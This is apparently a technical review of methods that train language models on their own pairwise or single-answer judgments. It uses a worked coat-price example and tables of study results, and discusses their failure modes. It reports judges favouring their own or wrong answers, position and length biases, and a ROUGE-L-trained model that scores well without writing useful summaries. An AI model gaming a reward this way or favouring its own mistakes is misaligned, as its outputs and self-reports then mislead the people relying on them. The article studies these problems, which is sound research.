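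SERL also trains the judge. A verdict earns +1 if the winning answer has a higher win rate than the losing one, −1 if it has a lower one, and 0 if the two are tied. On the coat question, the verdicts on the five clear pairs would earn +1 and those comparing B and C would earn 0. This reward measures the judge's consistency, so a judge that always ranked B first would earn the same reward as one that always ranked A first.

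### When every candidate is wrong, or every one is right

GRPO measures each answer's advantage relative to the group's average reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. They can all be zero, but if one answer has a negative advantage, at least one other must have a positive one.

Suppose the model answers the coat question with 80, 70, 60 and 100 dollars, all wrong. An accurate verifier gives each answer a 0. Because the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) But a judge that ranks the four answers must put one first. If it prefers 80 dollars, that answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the model becomes more likely to give it. DPO has the same problem because it would train on 80 dollars as the preferred answer.

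More careful ranking can't make the average win rate reflect the overall quality of a group of answers. Each comparison in a full round robin is worth one point, so the average is always 0.5, however good or bad the answers are.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault for judges that give scores. A wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average, which happens often on hard tasks and early in training. The paper's remedy is to subtract either the group's average or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher, from each score. If four wrong answers score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.5, so the best of them gets an advantage of 1.5. With a pass mark of 5, the four get advantages of −1, −2, −3 and −4, so the model learns to avoid them all. This remedy doesn't work for win rates because no win rate separates right answers from wrong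 ones.

Rewarding the least wrong answer can help a model. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Its remaining wrong answers became up to 9.0% less wrong, and up to 7.0% of its answers became correct. In these tasks, some wrong answers were better than others, such as one that filled in two of three blanks correctly or found a path only slightly too long. In the coat question, neither wrong answer is better, since 80 and 70 dollars are equally far from 75.

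Those results used GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger model than the one being trained. When Llama 3 8B itself compared pairs of wrong answers from several models, it picked the less wrong one 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. A model that trains on its own ranking of wrong answers may therefore be learning mostly from noise.

When every candidate answer is acceptable, an accurate verifier gives each one a reward of 1, so the model doesn't change. A ranking can still teach the model to prefer a clear solution to a muddled one with the same result. It does this partly by making some correct answers less likely, because the lower half of the ranking receives below-average rewards.

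| Candidates | Accurate verification | Accurate ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | No change | A wrong answer becomes more likely |
| Some right, some wrong | Right answers become more likely, wrong ones less | The best become more likely, the worst less, and a right answer may be penalized if most are right |
| All right | No change | The better right answers become more likely, the weaker ones less |

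Groups in which every answer gets the same verdict are common. Niu and colleagues report that late in training, fewer than 40% of questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, so most of the computation did very little to train the model. *DAPO* (2025) discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This avoids diluting the update, but the model also misses anything it could learn from ranking the answers in all-right groups.

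### Ways to avoid rewarding a wrong answer

One precaution is to ignore comparisons whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the candidate answers into random pairs and has a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If they disagree, neither answer counts toward the update, so a question has no effect on training when the verdicts disagree for every pair. The shortest winner gets the full reward, and a winner twice as long gets half.

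This needs few comparisons, but the result depends on the draw. Leaving length aside, the coat answers can be paired in three ways:

| Pairs | More likely | Less likely | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A, C | B, D | None |
| A–D and B–C | A | D | B, C |
| A–C and B–D | A, B | C, D | None |

The top row matches the true labels exactly, but the bottom row encourages B's wrong price and discourages C's right one. B and C each average zero over all three, as they did with the full round robin.

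When every answer in a group is wrong, dropping unstable pairs helps if the judge has no firm preference among the answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on pairs of wrong answers from 49.6% to 53.3%. But if the judge prefers 80 dollars to 70 in both orders, the pair remains and the model still learns a wrong price.

A "none of these" option handles the case where every candidate is wrong. If the judge chooses it, the program gives every candidate the same reward, so the question doesn't change the model. This works only if the judge chooses "none" when it should, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended not to choose such an option. The program could instead skip any question on which the probability of "none" exceeds a cut-off.

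A more thorough solution is to verify the answers before ranking them. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, rank only the answers that pass a check. A failed answer gets a reward of 0, and an answer that passes gets

$$R_i = 1 + \lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s}), \qquad s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{m - 1}$$

Here m is the number of answers that passed, bᵢ is how many of them rank below answer i, and cᵢ is how many tie with it. So sᵢ is answer i's win rate among the passing answers, and s̄ is the average win rate. The number λ, which Jia and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the ranking matters. If only one answer passes, its reward is 1. If none pass, all the rewards are 0 and the model doesn't change.

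The table shows this applied to the coat answers, once with an accurate check and once with the careless verdicts that accepted B. The ranking still puts A first, with B and C tied.

| Candidate | Accurate check: reward → advantage | Careless check: reward → advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 → +1.63 | 1.5 → +1.41 |
| B | 0 → −0.82 | 0.75 → 0 |
| C | 0.5 → 0 | 0.75 → 0 |
| D | 0 → −0.82 | 0 → −1.41 |

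With an accurate check, the model learns to avoid the two wrong prices and to prefer the clearer of the two right answers. Training does not encourage C, though halving λ would give it an advantage of +0.47. With the careless check, the advantages are the same as those from the plain win rates, so the filter has no effect. It helps only when the verifier catches mistakes that the ranking misses.

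Jia and colleagues trained a model on questions about images and counted an answer as reliable only if it was correct and its reasoning supported it. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6% but left reliable answers at about 47%. Adding a reward based on a separate model's ranking of the correct answers raised reliable answers to 54.7%, compared with 52.3% when the separate model scored each answer on its own. Ranking correct answers can therefore improve a model in ways that rewarding correctness alone doesn't. These results show what the method can do under good conditions, since the researchers had an answer key for checking correctness and didn't rely on the model being trained to rank its own answers.

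As another safeguard, Niu and colleagues set a minimum advantage for correct answers and a maximum for incorrect ones, so a low ranking in a strong group can't penalize a correct answer much. This also requires knowing which answers are correct.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons only to break ties. A separate judge scores eight answers to a medical question against a list of criteria. If all eight end up with the same reward, the judge compares them in four random pairs. An answer that wins regardless of which one the judge sees first gets an advantage of +1, and its opponent gets −1. This provides a training signal when equal scores would provide none. But the rule applies to any tie, so eight equally bad answers would still produce winners. Restricting it to ties above a pass mark would avoid that.

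When a group has no correct answer, *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) picks one failed answer at random and rewards the others for differing from it, without judging their quality. The reward encourages the model to try something new. This too makes some wrong answers more likely, but because they are unusual rather than because they look convincing.

### What such training can achieve at most

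A model that trains on its own judgments gets no new facts from outside. Huang and colleagues explain how it can improve anyway by describing the process as "sharpening", in which training moves probability toward the answers that the model itself evaluates most highly. In their notation, a fully sharpened model gives

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\ r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

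where π_base is the starting model, r_self is the score it gives to answer y, and arg max means the answer with the highest score. The model may already "know" this answer in the sense that it would recognise it, yet seldom write it. Sampling many answers and choosing among them finds it at a high cost per question, and training pays that cost in advance.

*TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers to a question share the same wrong result, 10 are correct and four are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 18, so under GRPO each of them gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct answer gets −1.13. Repeated updates make the correct answer rarer and harder to recover. A judge that picked out the 10 correct answers would give them +1.48 each and the rest −0.67. Self-preference could therefore reinforce a correct answer that the model gives less than a third of the time,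 which majority voting can't do here.

The model must also produce the answer often enough for it to reach the judge. If it gives the right answer once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 contains it only about 15% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is the average over questions of 1 divided by the probability of the target answer. It is 100 if the model gives the target once in 100 attempts. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can need fewer samples, but the proof requires further assumptions about the model.

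Huang and colleagues show that once a complete answer has a probability above one half, generating at temperature zero is certain to return it, so the target doesn't need a probability close to 1.

Their detailed proofs score an answer by its likelihood rather than by a judge's choice, so they establish how hard it is to reach the highest-scoring answer but not whether a model's comparisons favor correct answers. If the judge consistently prefers 80 dollars for the coat, perfect sharpening produces a model that always answers 80. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* similarly concludes that rewards based on voting and confidence improve a model when its confidence matches correctness and reinforce its errors otherwise.

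In the invented set of ten questions from the start, training on a perfect judge's selections could raise the single-attempt score from 60% to 80%. To go further, the model would have to start producing right answers to the two questions it always got wrong, perhaps by applying what it learned from the other eight. It can't learn the right answers to those two by choosing among its own wrong ones.

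## Do models trained on their own choices get better?

Several models have improved after training on their own choices. Most of the evidence comes from summaries, stories and general questions, where other language models judged the improvement. The studies differ in how much outside help the model had. In some, the reward came entirely from the model's comparisons of its own answers. In others, the model first learned from human or AI preferences how to judge answers, or the reward came from program tests.

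### SERL: training on win rates

Ou and colleagues came closest to training a model only on its own choices. They used SERL to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to summarize news articles, continue stories and answer general questions. They took only the prompts from existing datasets, so the training used no reference answers or human preferences.

For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and judged each of the six pairs four times. Each answer earned a reward based on its win rate, adjusted for length, and the judgments earned a separate reward for consistency.

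Ou and colleagues tested SERL on general questions using AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. SERL raised this rate from 52.37% to 59.90%. The table compares SERL with other methods of training Qwen3-8B on its own signals.

| Training method | Source of the reward | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
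|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.37% | 55.07% |
| Self-Rewarding | Self-rating | 51.29% | 53.69% |
| Meta-Rewarding | Self-rating, with training for the judge | 54.73% | 55.93% |
| RLSC | The model's confidence | 52.11% | 51.81% |
| Online DPO | Pairwise comparisons | 54.07% | 59.74% |
| SERL without the judge's reward | Win rates | 54.50% | 65.47% |
| SERL | Win rates, with training for the judge | 59.90% | 69.88% |

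Comparing answers doesn't explain the whole result. On the length-controlled measure, online DPO and SERL without the judge's reward gained about 2 points each, no more than Meta-Rewarding did with self-rating. SERL gained the other 5.4 points only when it also trained the judge. Comparison has a clearer advantage in the plain win rates, but they don't correct for length.

The judge's reward measures consistency rather than quality, and it probably helps so much because it reduces noise. If the judge prefers A to C in three of four comparisons, the reward encourages it to prefer A every time, so later rankings depend less on chance.

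Ou and colleagues also removed other parts of the method:

- When they rewarded only the judgments and not the answers, the length-controlled win rate was 51.47%, slightly below the untrained model's. Practice at judging did not by itself improve the answers.
- When they stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge began to favour whichever came second, and the win rate reached only 54.01%.
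- When they removed the length rule, summaries grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few rounds, compared with about 600 when the rule was in place.

Swapping the order therefore mattered about as much as training the judge. Researchers who train on pairwise choices without controlling for position could wrongly conclude that the choices themselves are a poor reward.

### Summaries and stories

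For summaries and stories, Ou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the outputs of two models, presenting each pair in both orders. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred SERL's output, counting a tie as half a win.

| SERL against | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| Self-Rewarding | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| Online DPO | 55.2% | 50.5% |
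| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 46.7% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B won 37.3% of its summary comparisons and 33.0% of its story comparisons against Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. Training with SERL closed most of that gap. But on stories, SERL did no better than online DPO, a simpler method that also uses the model's own comparisons.

SERL's stories were 21% longer than the original model's, which may explain part of its lead over that model. Length can't explain its lead over the self-rating methods on stories, because those methods produced even longer ones.

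GPT-4o's preferences are an imperfect measure of quality. In an example from Ou and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4o prefers SERL's summary of a football match and judges both summaries factually accurate, even though SERL's mentions "the need for summer transfers" and the article says only that the losing side in a long rivalry has work to do in the summer. Ou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, but two related models may overlook the same errors.

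An outside reward isn't necessarily better than the model's own judgment. Ou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B using ROUGE-L as the reward, which scores summaries by how long a sequence of words they share with human-written ones. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to this model's 99.2% of the time. The ROUGE-L model's summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, so it had probably learned to score well without writing useful summaries.

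### Is self-rating a fair rival in these tests?

The Self-Rewarding baseline did worse than the untrained model on AlpacaEval. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model first trains on example answers and example evaluations. Ou and colleagues removed that stage because it would have given the baseline outside help that SERL didn't have. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but the result doesn't show that self-rating is useless, because the baseline lacked preparation that the method's inventors considered necessary.

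The methods also use different training procedures. Self-Rewarding builds a set of preferred and rejected answers, trains on it with DPO, and repeats the process. SERL uses a form of GRPO and samples new answers throughout training. Ou and colleagues kept the recommended settings for each baseline and didn't match the number of judgments, so some of SERL's advantage could come from training on newer answers or using more judgments.

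### Scoring one answer, two answers or three

In a second study, in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) changed only the form of judgment. They used Qwen3-1.7B both to write answers and to judge them. They trained it on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the model wrote eight answers to each prompt.

In the pairwise version, the judge saw two answers together and scored each from 0 to 10. An answer's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. This mixes self-preference with self-rating, because the judge could compare the answers but the reward used their scores and didn't record which answer won.

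Aggarwal and colleagues tested three other versions. In one, the judge received one answer at a time. In another, it compared every answer with one randomly chosen answer, the pivot. In the last, it received three answers together. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on two parts of ArenaHard 2.0, a harder benchmark that also uses a language model as judge.

| What the judge saw | Judgments for eight answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
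|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| An answer and the pivot | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every group of three | 56 or more | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

On all three measures, judging every pair of answers worked better than judging single answers. The difference was clearest on the hard prompts, where training on single-answer scores brought no improvement. On creative writing, the margins of error overlap.

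But judging every pair took seven times as many judgments as scoring single answers, because the judge saw each of the 28 pairs in both orders. The pivot needed only 14 judgments, but it reduced the lead over single-answer scoring on AlpacaEval from 3.8 points to 0.9. The plain win rate was lower with the pivot than with single-answer scoring, at 42.8% against 46.2%.

Some of the lead may therefore come from the larger number of judgments, as with V1-Infer, and Aggarwal and colleagues didn't report a test with repeated scores for single answers. It's also possible that comparisons help only when each answer is compared with several different ones, since comparing answers with a very good or very bad pivot reveals little about how the others rank.

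Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own judgments also worked about as well as training it on another model's. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained it with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had learned from preference data, it scored 43.0% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the 43.9% it scored with pairwise self-judging.

The gain was larger when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. In that setting, pairwise self-judging raised its length-controlled win rate from 27.8% to 41.4%, while Skywork's rewards raised it to 34.9%. The judge still reasoned before scoring, so some of the improvement may come from teaching the model to give directly the kind of answer it would otherwise recognise only after reasoning.

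### Learning from the strength of a preference

In 2024, Zhai and colleagues trained models on how strongly they preferred one of their answers to another. Suppose a model judges that answer A has an 80% chance of being better than answer B. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that A won, and keeps pushing the model to favour A more strongly. Zhai and colleagues' loss uses the 80% as a target, so the pair stops changing the model once the probabilities it assigns to the two answers imply an 80% preference for A.

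When they replaced the 80% with a plain win in their experiments, training on the model's own fresh answers worked poorly, which they attribute to overfitting. A judge with only slight confidence may do less damage if the training accounts for its uncertainty.

To save computation, the judge compares only some pairs of answers. It first ranks the answers by how strongly it prefers each one to a blank reply. The program then pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. This produced better and more stable results than random pairing, probably because it mixes easy comparisons with close ones.

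Most of their experiments needed outside preferences because the main model, TinyLlama, has only 1.1 billion parameters and was a poor judge. Without training on preferences, its choices matched people's on 45% of pairs of chatbot replies and 52% of pairs of summaries, which is close to chance. After training on the full preference datasets, these figures rose to 70% and 71%.

The researchers then froze a copy of TinyLlama as the judge and trained TinyLlama on the copy's choices. They compared this with a conventional method in which a separate reward model learns from the same preferences. The table shows scores from two other models that had learned human preferences. Higher scores are better, but the two columns use different scales.

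| Training method | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Copying preferred answers | 0.919 | 1.93 |
| DPO on the preference data | 0.896 | 2.24 |
| Separate reward model | 0.932 | 2.78 |
| The model's own choices | 0.958 | 2.97 |
| The model's own choices, with 2% of the preference data | 0.955 | 3.01 |

With only 2% of the data, the judge's agreement with people fell to 57% for replies and 62% for summaries, yet the trained models scored about the same. A weak judge can therefore be enough, perhaps because its random errors partly cancel over many pairs. The scoring models may also have been unable to detect the difference.

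### Self-improvement without preference data

Zhai and colleagues also ran one experiment without collecting preferences to train the judge. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger model already trained to follow instructions, which chose the same summary as people in 67% of pairs without further training. They had it write 21 summaries for each of 200 forum posts and trained it on its own preferences among them. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 95% of the time.

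This is a striking result for so few prompts, and the reward came entirely from the model's own choices. But Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their judges tended to favour longer answers and that training made the model's answers longer. GPT-4 can also favour longer answers, and the 95% isn't corrected for length. It shows that the summaries moved towards what GPT-4 prefers, but not how much better they became for a reader who wanted a short summary.

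They also report that their method learned more from each prompt than Self-Rewarding did. They gave both methods the same judging prompt, so this doesn't test whether choosing works better than rating. The difference came from how each method formed the pairs and learned from them.

### SELF-JUDGE

In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B both to write answers and to judge them. Their method, SELF-JUDGE, uses each human preference twice. The model learns to write the preferred answer, and it also learns to name the better answer when shown both.

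Training in each skill, writing and judging, also improved the other. A model trained only to judge agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs, while one also trained to write, using the same data, agreed on 68.3%.

Lee and colleagues then made two copies of the model. One wrote two answers to each prompt, and the other, a frozen judge, chose between them in both orders. They trained the first copy on these choices with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on the first version of AlpacaEval. The columns differ in the models' preference data, which people labelled for HH-Helpful and GPT-4 labelled for UltraFeedback.

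| Training method | HH-Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Copying preferred answers | 24.8% | 69.0% |
| DPO on the preference data | 35.1% | 80.3% |
| Separate reward model | 33.5% | 71.7% |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.9% | 80.8% |

With HH-Helpful, training on the model's own choices did almost 10 points better than training directly on the human preferences. With UltraFeedback, it gained only 0.5 points over DPO, or about four of the benchmark's 805 questions. GPT-4 both supplied the UltraFeedback preferences and judged the benchmark, so training directly on those preferences may already have taught the model most of what scores well on the benchmark.

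The large gain on HH-Helpful depended on generating new answers during training. In a separate comparison that started from the same judging model, the win rate was 28.6% with the fixed dataset, 32.0% with answers collected in advance, and 44.9% with new answers generated as the model changed.

Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's token probability as a numerical reward. This produced win rates of 26% to 30%, compared with 33.5% for a conventional reward model. They conclude that the judge's choices were reliable enough to form training pairs, but that its probabilities didn't measure quality well. Zhai and colleagues benefited from such probabilities, but they used them as targets for comparing two answers rather than as a score for a single answer.

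### What the model still gained from choosing

Choosing among several answers still helped after training. Once SELF-JUDGE had been trained on UltraFeedback, Lee and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each question and choose one through a knockout tournament. This raised its win rate from 80.8% to 84.5%.

The gain was larger when the judge had learned to apply separate principles, such as honesty and helpfulness, and to give reasons. That version agreed with the preference labels on 84.0% of pairs, compared with 80.5% for the simpler judge. Its single answers were no better, with a win rate of 80.0%, but choosing among 16 answers raised the win rate to 88.4%.

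Better judging therefore improved the selected answers much more than the single answers. The model could still pick out better answers than it usually wrote, so training had captured only part of the possible gain from its choices. Repeating the training improved the single answers further, though each round helped less than the one before. The model kept its ability to judge throughout these rounds.

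### V1-PairRL: learning to compare with true rewards

V1-Infer uses pairwise comparisons only to select answers. Singh and colleagues also developed a training method, V1-PairRL, in which a model learns at the same time to write programs and to compare them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems with tests.

A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so the model's choices never determined this reward. The tests also determined the reward for judging. The model saw two of its programs, rated each from 0 to 1, and received a reward only for a rating of at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for an incorrect one.

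V1-PairRL tests whether learning to compare answers helps or interferes with learning to write them, so it doesn't show that a model can improve from its unaided choices.

Training models on their own choices appears to help. Singh and colleagues gave every version eight outputs per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight for programs, while V1-PairRL used four for programs and four for comparisons. The table shows V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points. The last column compares it with V1-PointRL, which was trained to rate one program at a time. For that comparison, each model selected from 16 programs using the method it was trained to use.

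| Benchmark | Lead over ordinary training, single attempt | Lead over V1-PointRL, after selection |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +2.9 | +6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| CodeContests | +8.7 | +7.3 |

V1-PairRL wrote better programs than the model trained only to write them, even though it had practised on half as many. Singh and colleagues suggest that learning to judge also helps the model check its work while it reasons. The difference may also be partly because the trained models wrote longer reasoning and often reached the length limit, especially the one trained only to write programs. The researchers let cut-off answers continue briefly, but this may not have removed the disadvantage entirely.

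The comparison with V1-PointRL is unusually well controlled because both methods started from the same model and used the same problems, training settings and number of outputs. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL was about 6 points more accurate even on a single attempt, with no selection among several answers. The leads in the last column are less well controlled, because V1-PairRL could make two comparisons for every program while V1-PointRL rated each program once.

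The judge also needed training on the model's current answers. When Singh and colleagues instead trained it on programs that the original model had written in advance, the final model chose less accurately on all three benchmarks.

Aggarwal and colleagues found something similar with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. With a judge trained on answers from the model it would later teach, that model averaged 43.4% on five mathematics contests. With judges trained on other models' answers, the averages were 41.1% and 40.4%, below the 41.9% with a judge that had no special training. Self-evaluation has an advantage here because a model always has access to its own latest answers.

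### Self-verification on mathematics

Mathematics problems have answer keys, so researchers can check whether a model has become more accurate or only better at getting a judge's approval. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems using self-verification, with written reasoning before each verdict. The table shows the results with this judge and several others. The contest score averages five competitions, and the physics problems test whether the improvement extends to another subject.

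| Source of the reward | Does it use the correct answer? | Mathematics contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (self-verification) | No | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training as a judge | No | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | No | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| Answer-matching program | Yes | 35.7% | 16.0% |

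Training with self-verification raised the contest score by 3.6 points without using an answer key. This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate by training on its own judgments, because the final scores come from checking its answers against known ones. Giving the same small judge the correct answers added another 1.9 points, and using a much larger judge without them added 3.0.

The answer-matching program did badly because Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose answers are hard to match, such as long expressions with several equivalent forms. On 3,000 problems whose answers were easier to match, the same program raised the contest score to 39.6%. Self-verification came within a point of this score, though on different training problems.

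Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge better didn't help. Aggarwal and colleagues had a stronger model label its solutions as correct or incorrect, then trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B on those labels. The copy's accuracy as a judge barely changed, and the model that learned from it scored slightly lower than before. The same training made the 32-billion-parameter judge 10 points more accurate. A model may need to reach a certain level of ability before training it to judge is useful.

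Aggarwal and colleagues used only single-answer judgments for these mathematics problems and used pairwise judgments only for tasks without a definite answer. Their results therefore show that self-verification can work on mathematics, but they don't show whether self-preference would work better.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison of training methods would use the same starting model, prompts and amount of judging, and would measure the results by something other than a language model's judgments. The table shows how well the studies that compared pairwise and single-answer judging meet these conditions.

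| Study | Same starting model? | Same training procedure? | Equal judging? | Measure of success | Did the model's own judgments reward its answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Language models' preferences | Yes |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, 56 judgments against 8 | Language models' preferences | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, during training | Program tests | No |

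All three comparisons favour pairwise judging, so the advantage is less likely to come from a flaw in any one of them. But the two studies that used the model's own judgments as the reward also gave the pairwise method more judging or a different training procedure. The best-controlled comparison is therefore the one in which the model had the most outside help.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* found conflicts between one model's judgments, so the prompt could affect the result even if each method uses the same amount of judging. Testing several prompts for each method would show whether an advantage comes from pairwise judging or from one particular wording.

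## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its own judgments?

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in selection. When the judge only picks an answer, a wrong verdict affects only one reply. In training, it changes the model's weights, which a model that judges itself also uses for its next verdicts. Most experiments on these failures used judges that verify or rate one answer at a time, so applying their results to self-preference relies partly on inference.

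### Favouring its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own news summaries with summaries by people and by the other two models. When two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one showed self-preference bias. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the bias increased as recognition improved.

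Summaries have no answer key, so a model that preferred its own summary may sometimes have been right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their answers with those of seven others. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer, but it also chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

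That second figure may overstate the model's bias towards its own answers, because it comes only from questions that the model got wrong, where it may be a poor judge of any answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge favours the substitute just as strongly, the reason can't be that it wrote the original. Over 37,448 comparisons, uncertain judging of this kind explained 89.6% of the measured bias.

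The remaining bias varied widely between models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being better, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this was on only 20 problems. None of the four Llama models favored its own wrong answers in this way. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce it and seemed to make it worse in the Qwen models.

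When a model chooses among its own answers, a bias toward its own text can't decide the winner, because the model wrote them all. In self-verification, however, the same bias can raise a wrong answer's score above the cut-off.

The protection fails if the model favours some of its answers more than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that self-preference bias may be part of a wider preference for text that the judge finds predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own answers differ in how predictable they are to it. If the model is more inclined to write "80 dollars" than "75 dollars", this preference would favour B over A. The evidence comes from comparisons between different authors, so the strength of the effect among one model's answers is unknown.

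### Accepting its own mistakes

A model may also accept a wrong answer because it still has the misconception that produced the answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then verify the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how easy each mistake was to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the others' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

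When the models were asked to answer again without seeing their wrong answer, they made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of revision guided by the verdicts, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were accepted but still wrong, and at most 5.9% were correct.

Self-preference is just as vulnerable when all the candidates contain the same misconception. When they disagree, it has an advantage because the judge can see what to check. Jin and colleagues' remedy uses this idea by having the model produce a rival answer and turn the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. The model then answers that question in a fresh prompt that contains neither answer, and the result determines whether the original is accepted. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that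 judged without relying on the candidate.

A pairwise prompt could use the same technique. For A and B, the narrow question is whether the second 25% applies to 60 dollars or to 80. But the results come only from medical images, where false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher than on general images. An early version of the check also revoked 12.1% of correct acceptances.

### Tone, length and flattery

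Irrelevant differences in style sway judges more when they choose between answers than when they rate them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the chatbot reply that the judge had rejected from each pair, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but supposedly no better. The judges switched to the rewritten reply about 35% of the time when they compared the two directly, but the rewriting reversed the order of their scores only 9% of the time when they scored each reply separately.

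The researchers also made pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both replies the same score in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. When two answers are equally good, a pairwise judge seems to base its choice on some difference between them, and style may be the only one available.

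These results don't show that rating is the better reward. A coarse scale ignores small differences, including real ones, and the test with rewritten replies measured how often verdicts changed, not whether they were correct. The judges also weren't comparing their own answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence for the same weakness in pairwise judging, but also evidence that single-answer scoring is easier to exploit with text written to trick the judge.

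In training, a small stylistic preference can grow because each round rewards more of the same style. For example, SERL's summaries became much longer without its length rule. Tone is harder to control with a rule because it is harder to measure. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them. This reduced the bias and improved accuracy on a test with deliberately misleading answers. It takes extra computation, though a program could reuse an answer's assessment in every comparison that includes it.

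### A repeatable verdict that depended on order

Position bias affects only judges that compare answers side by side. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

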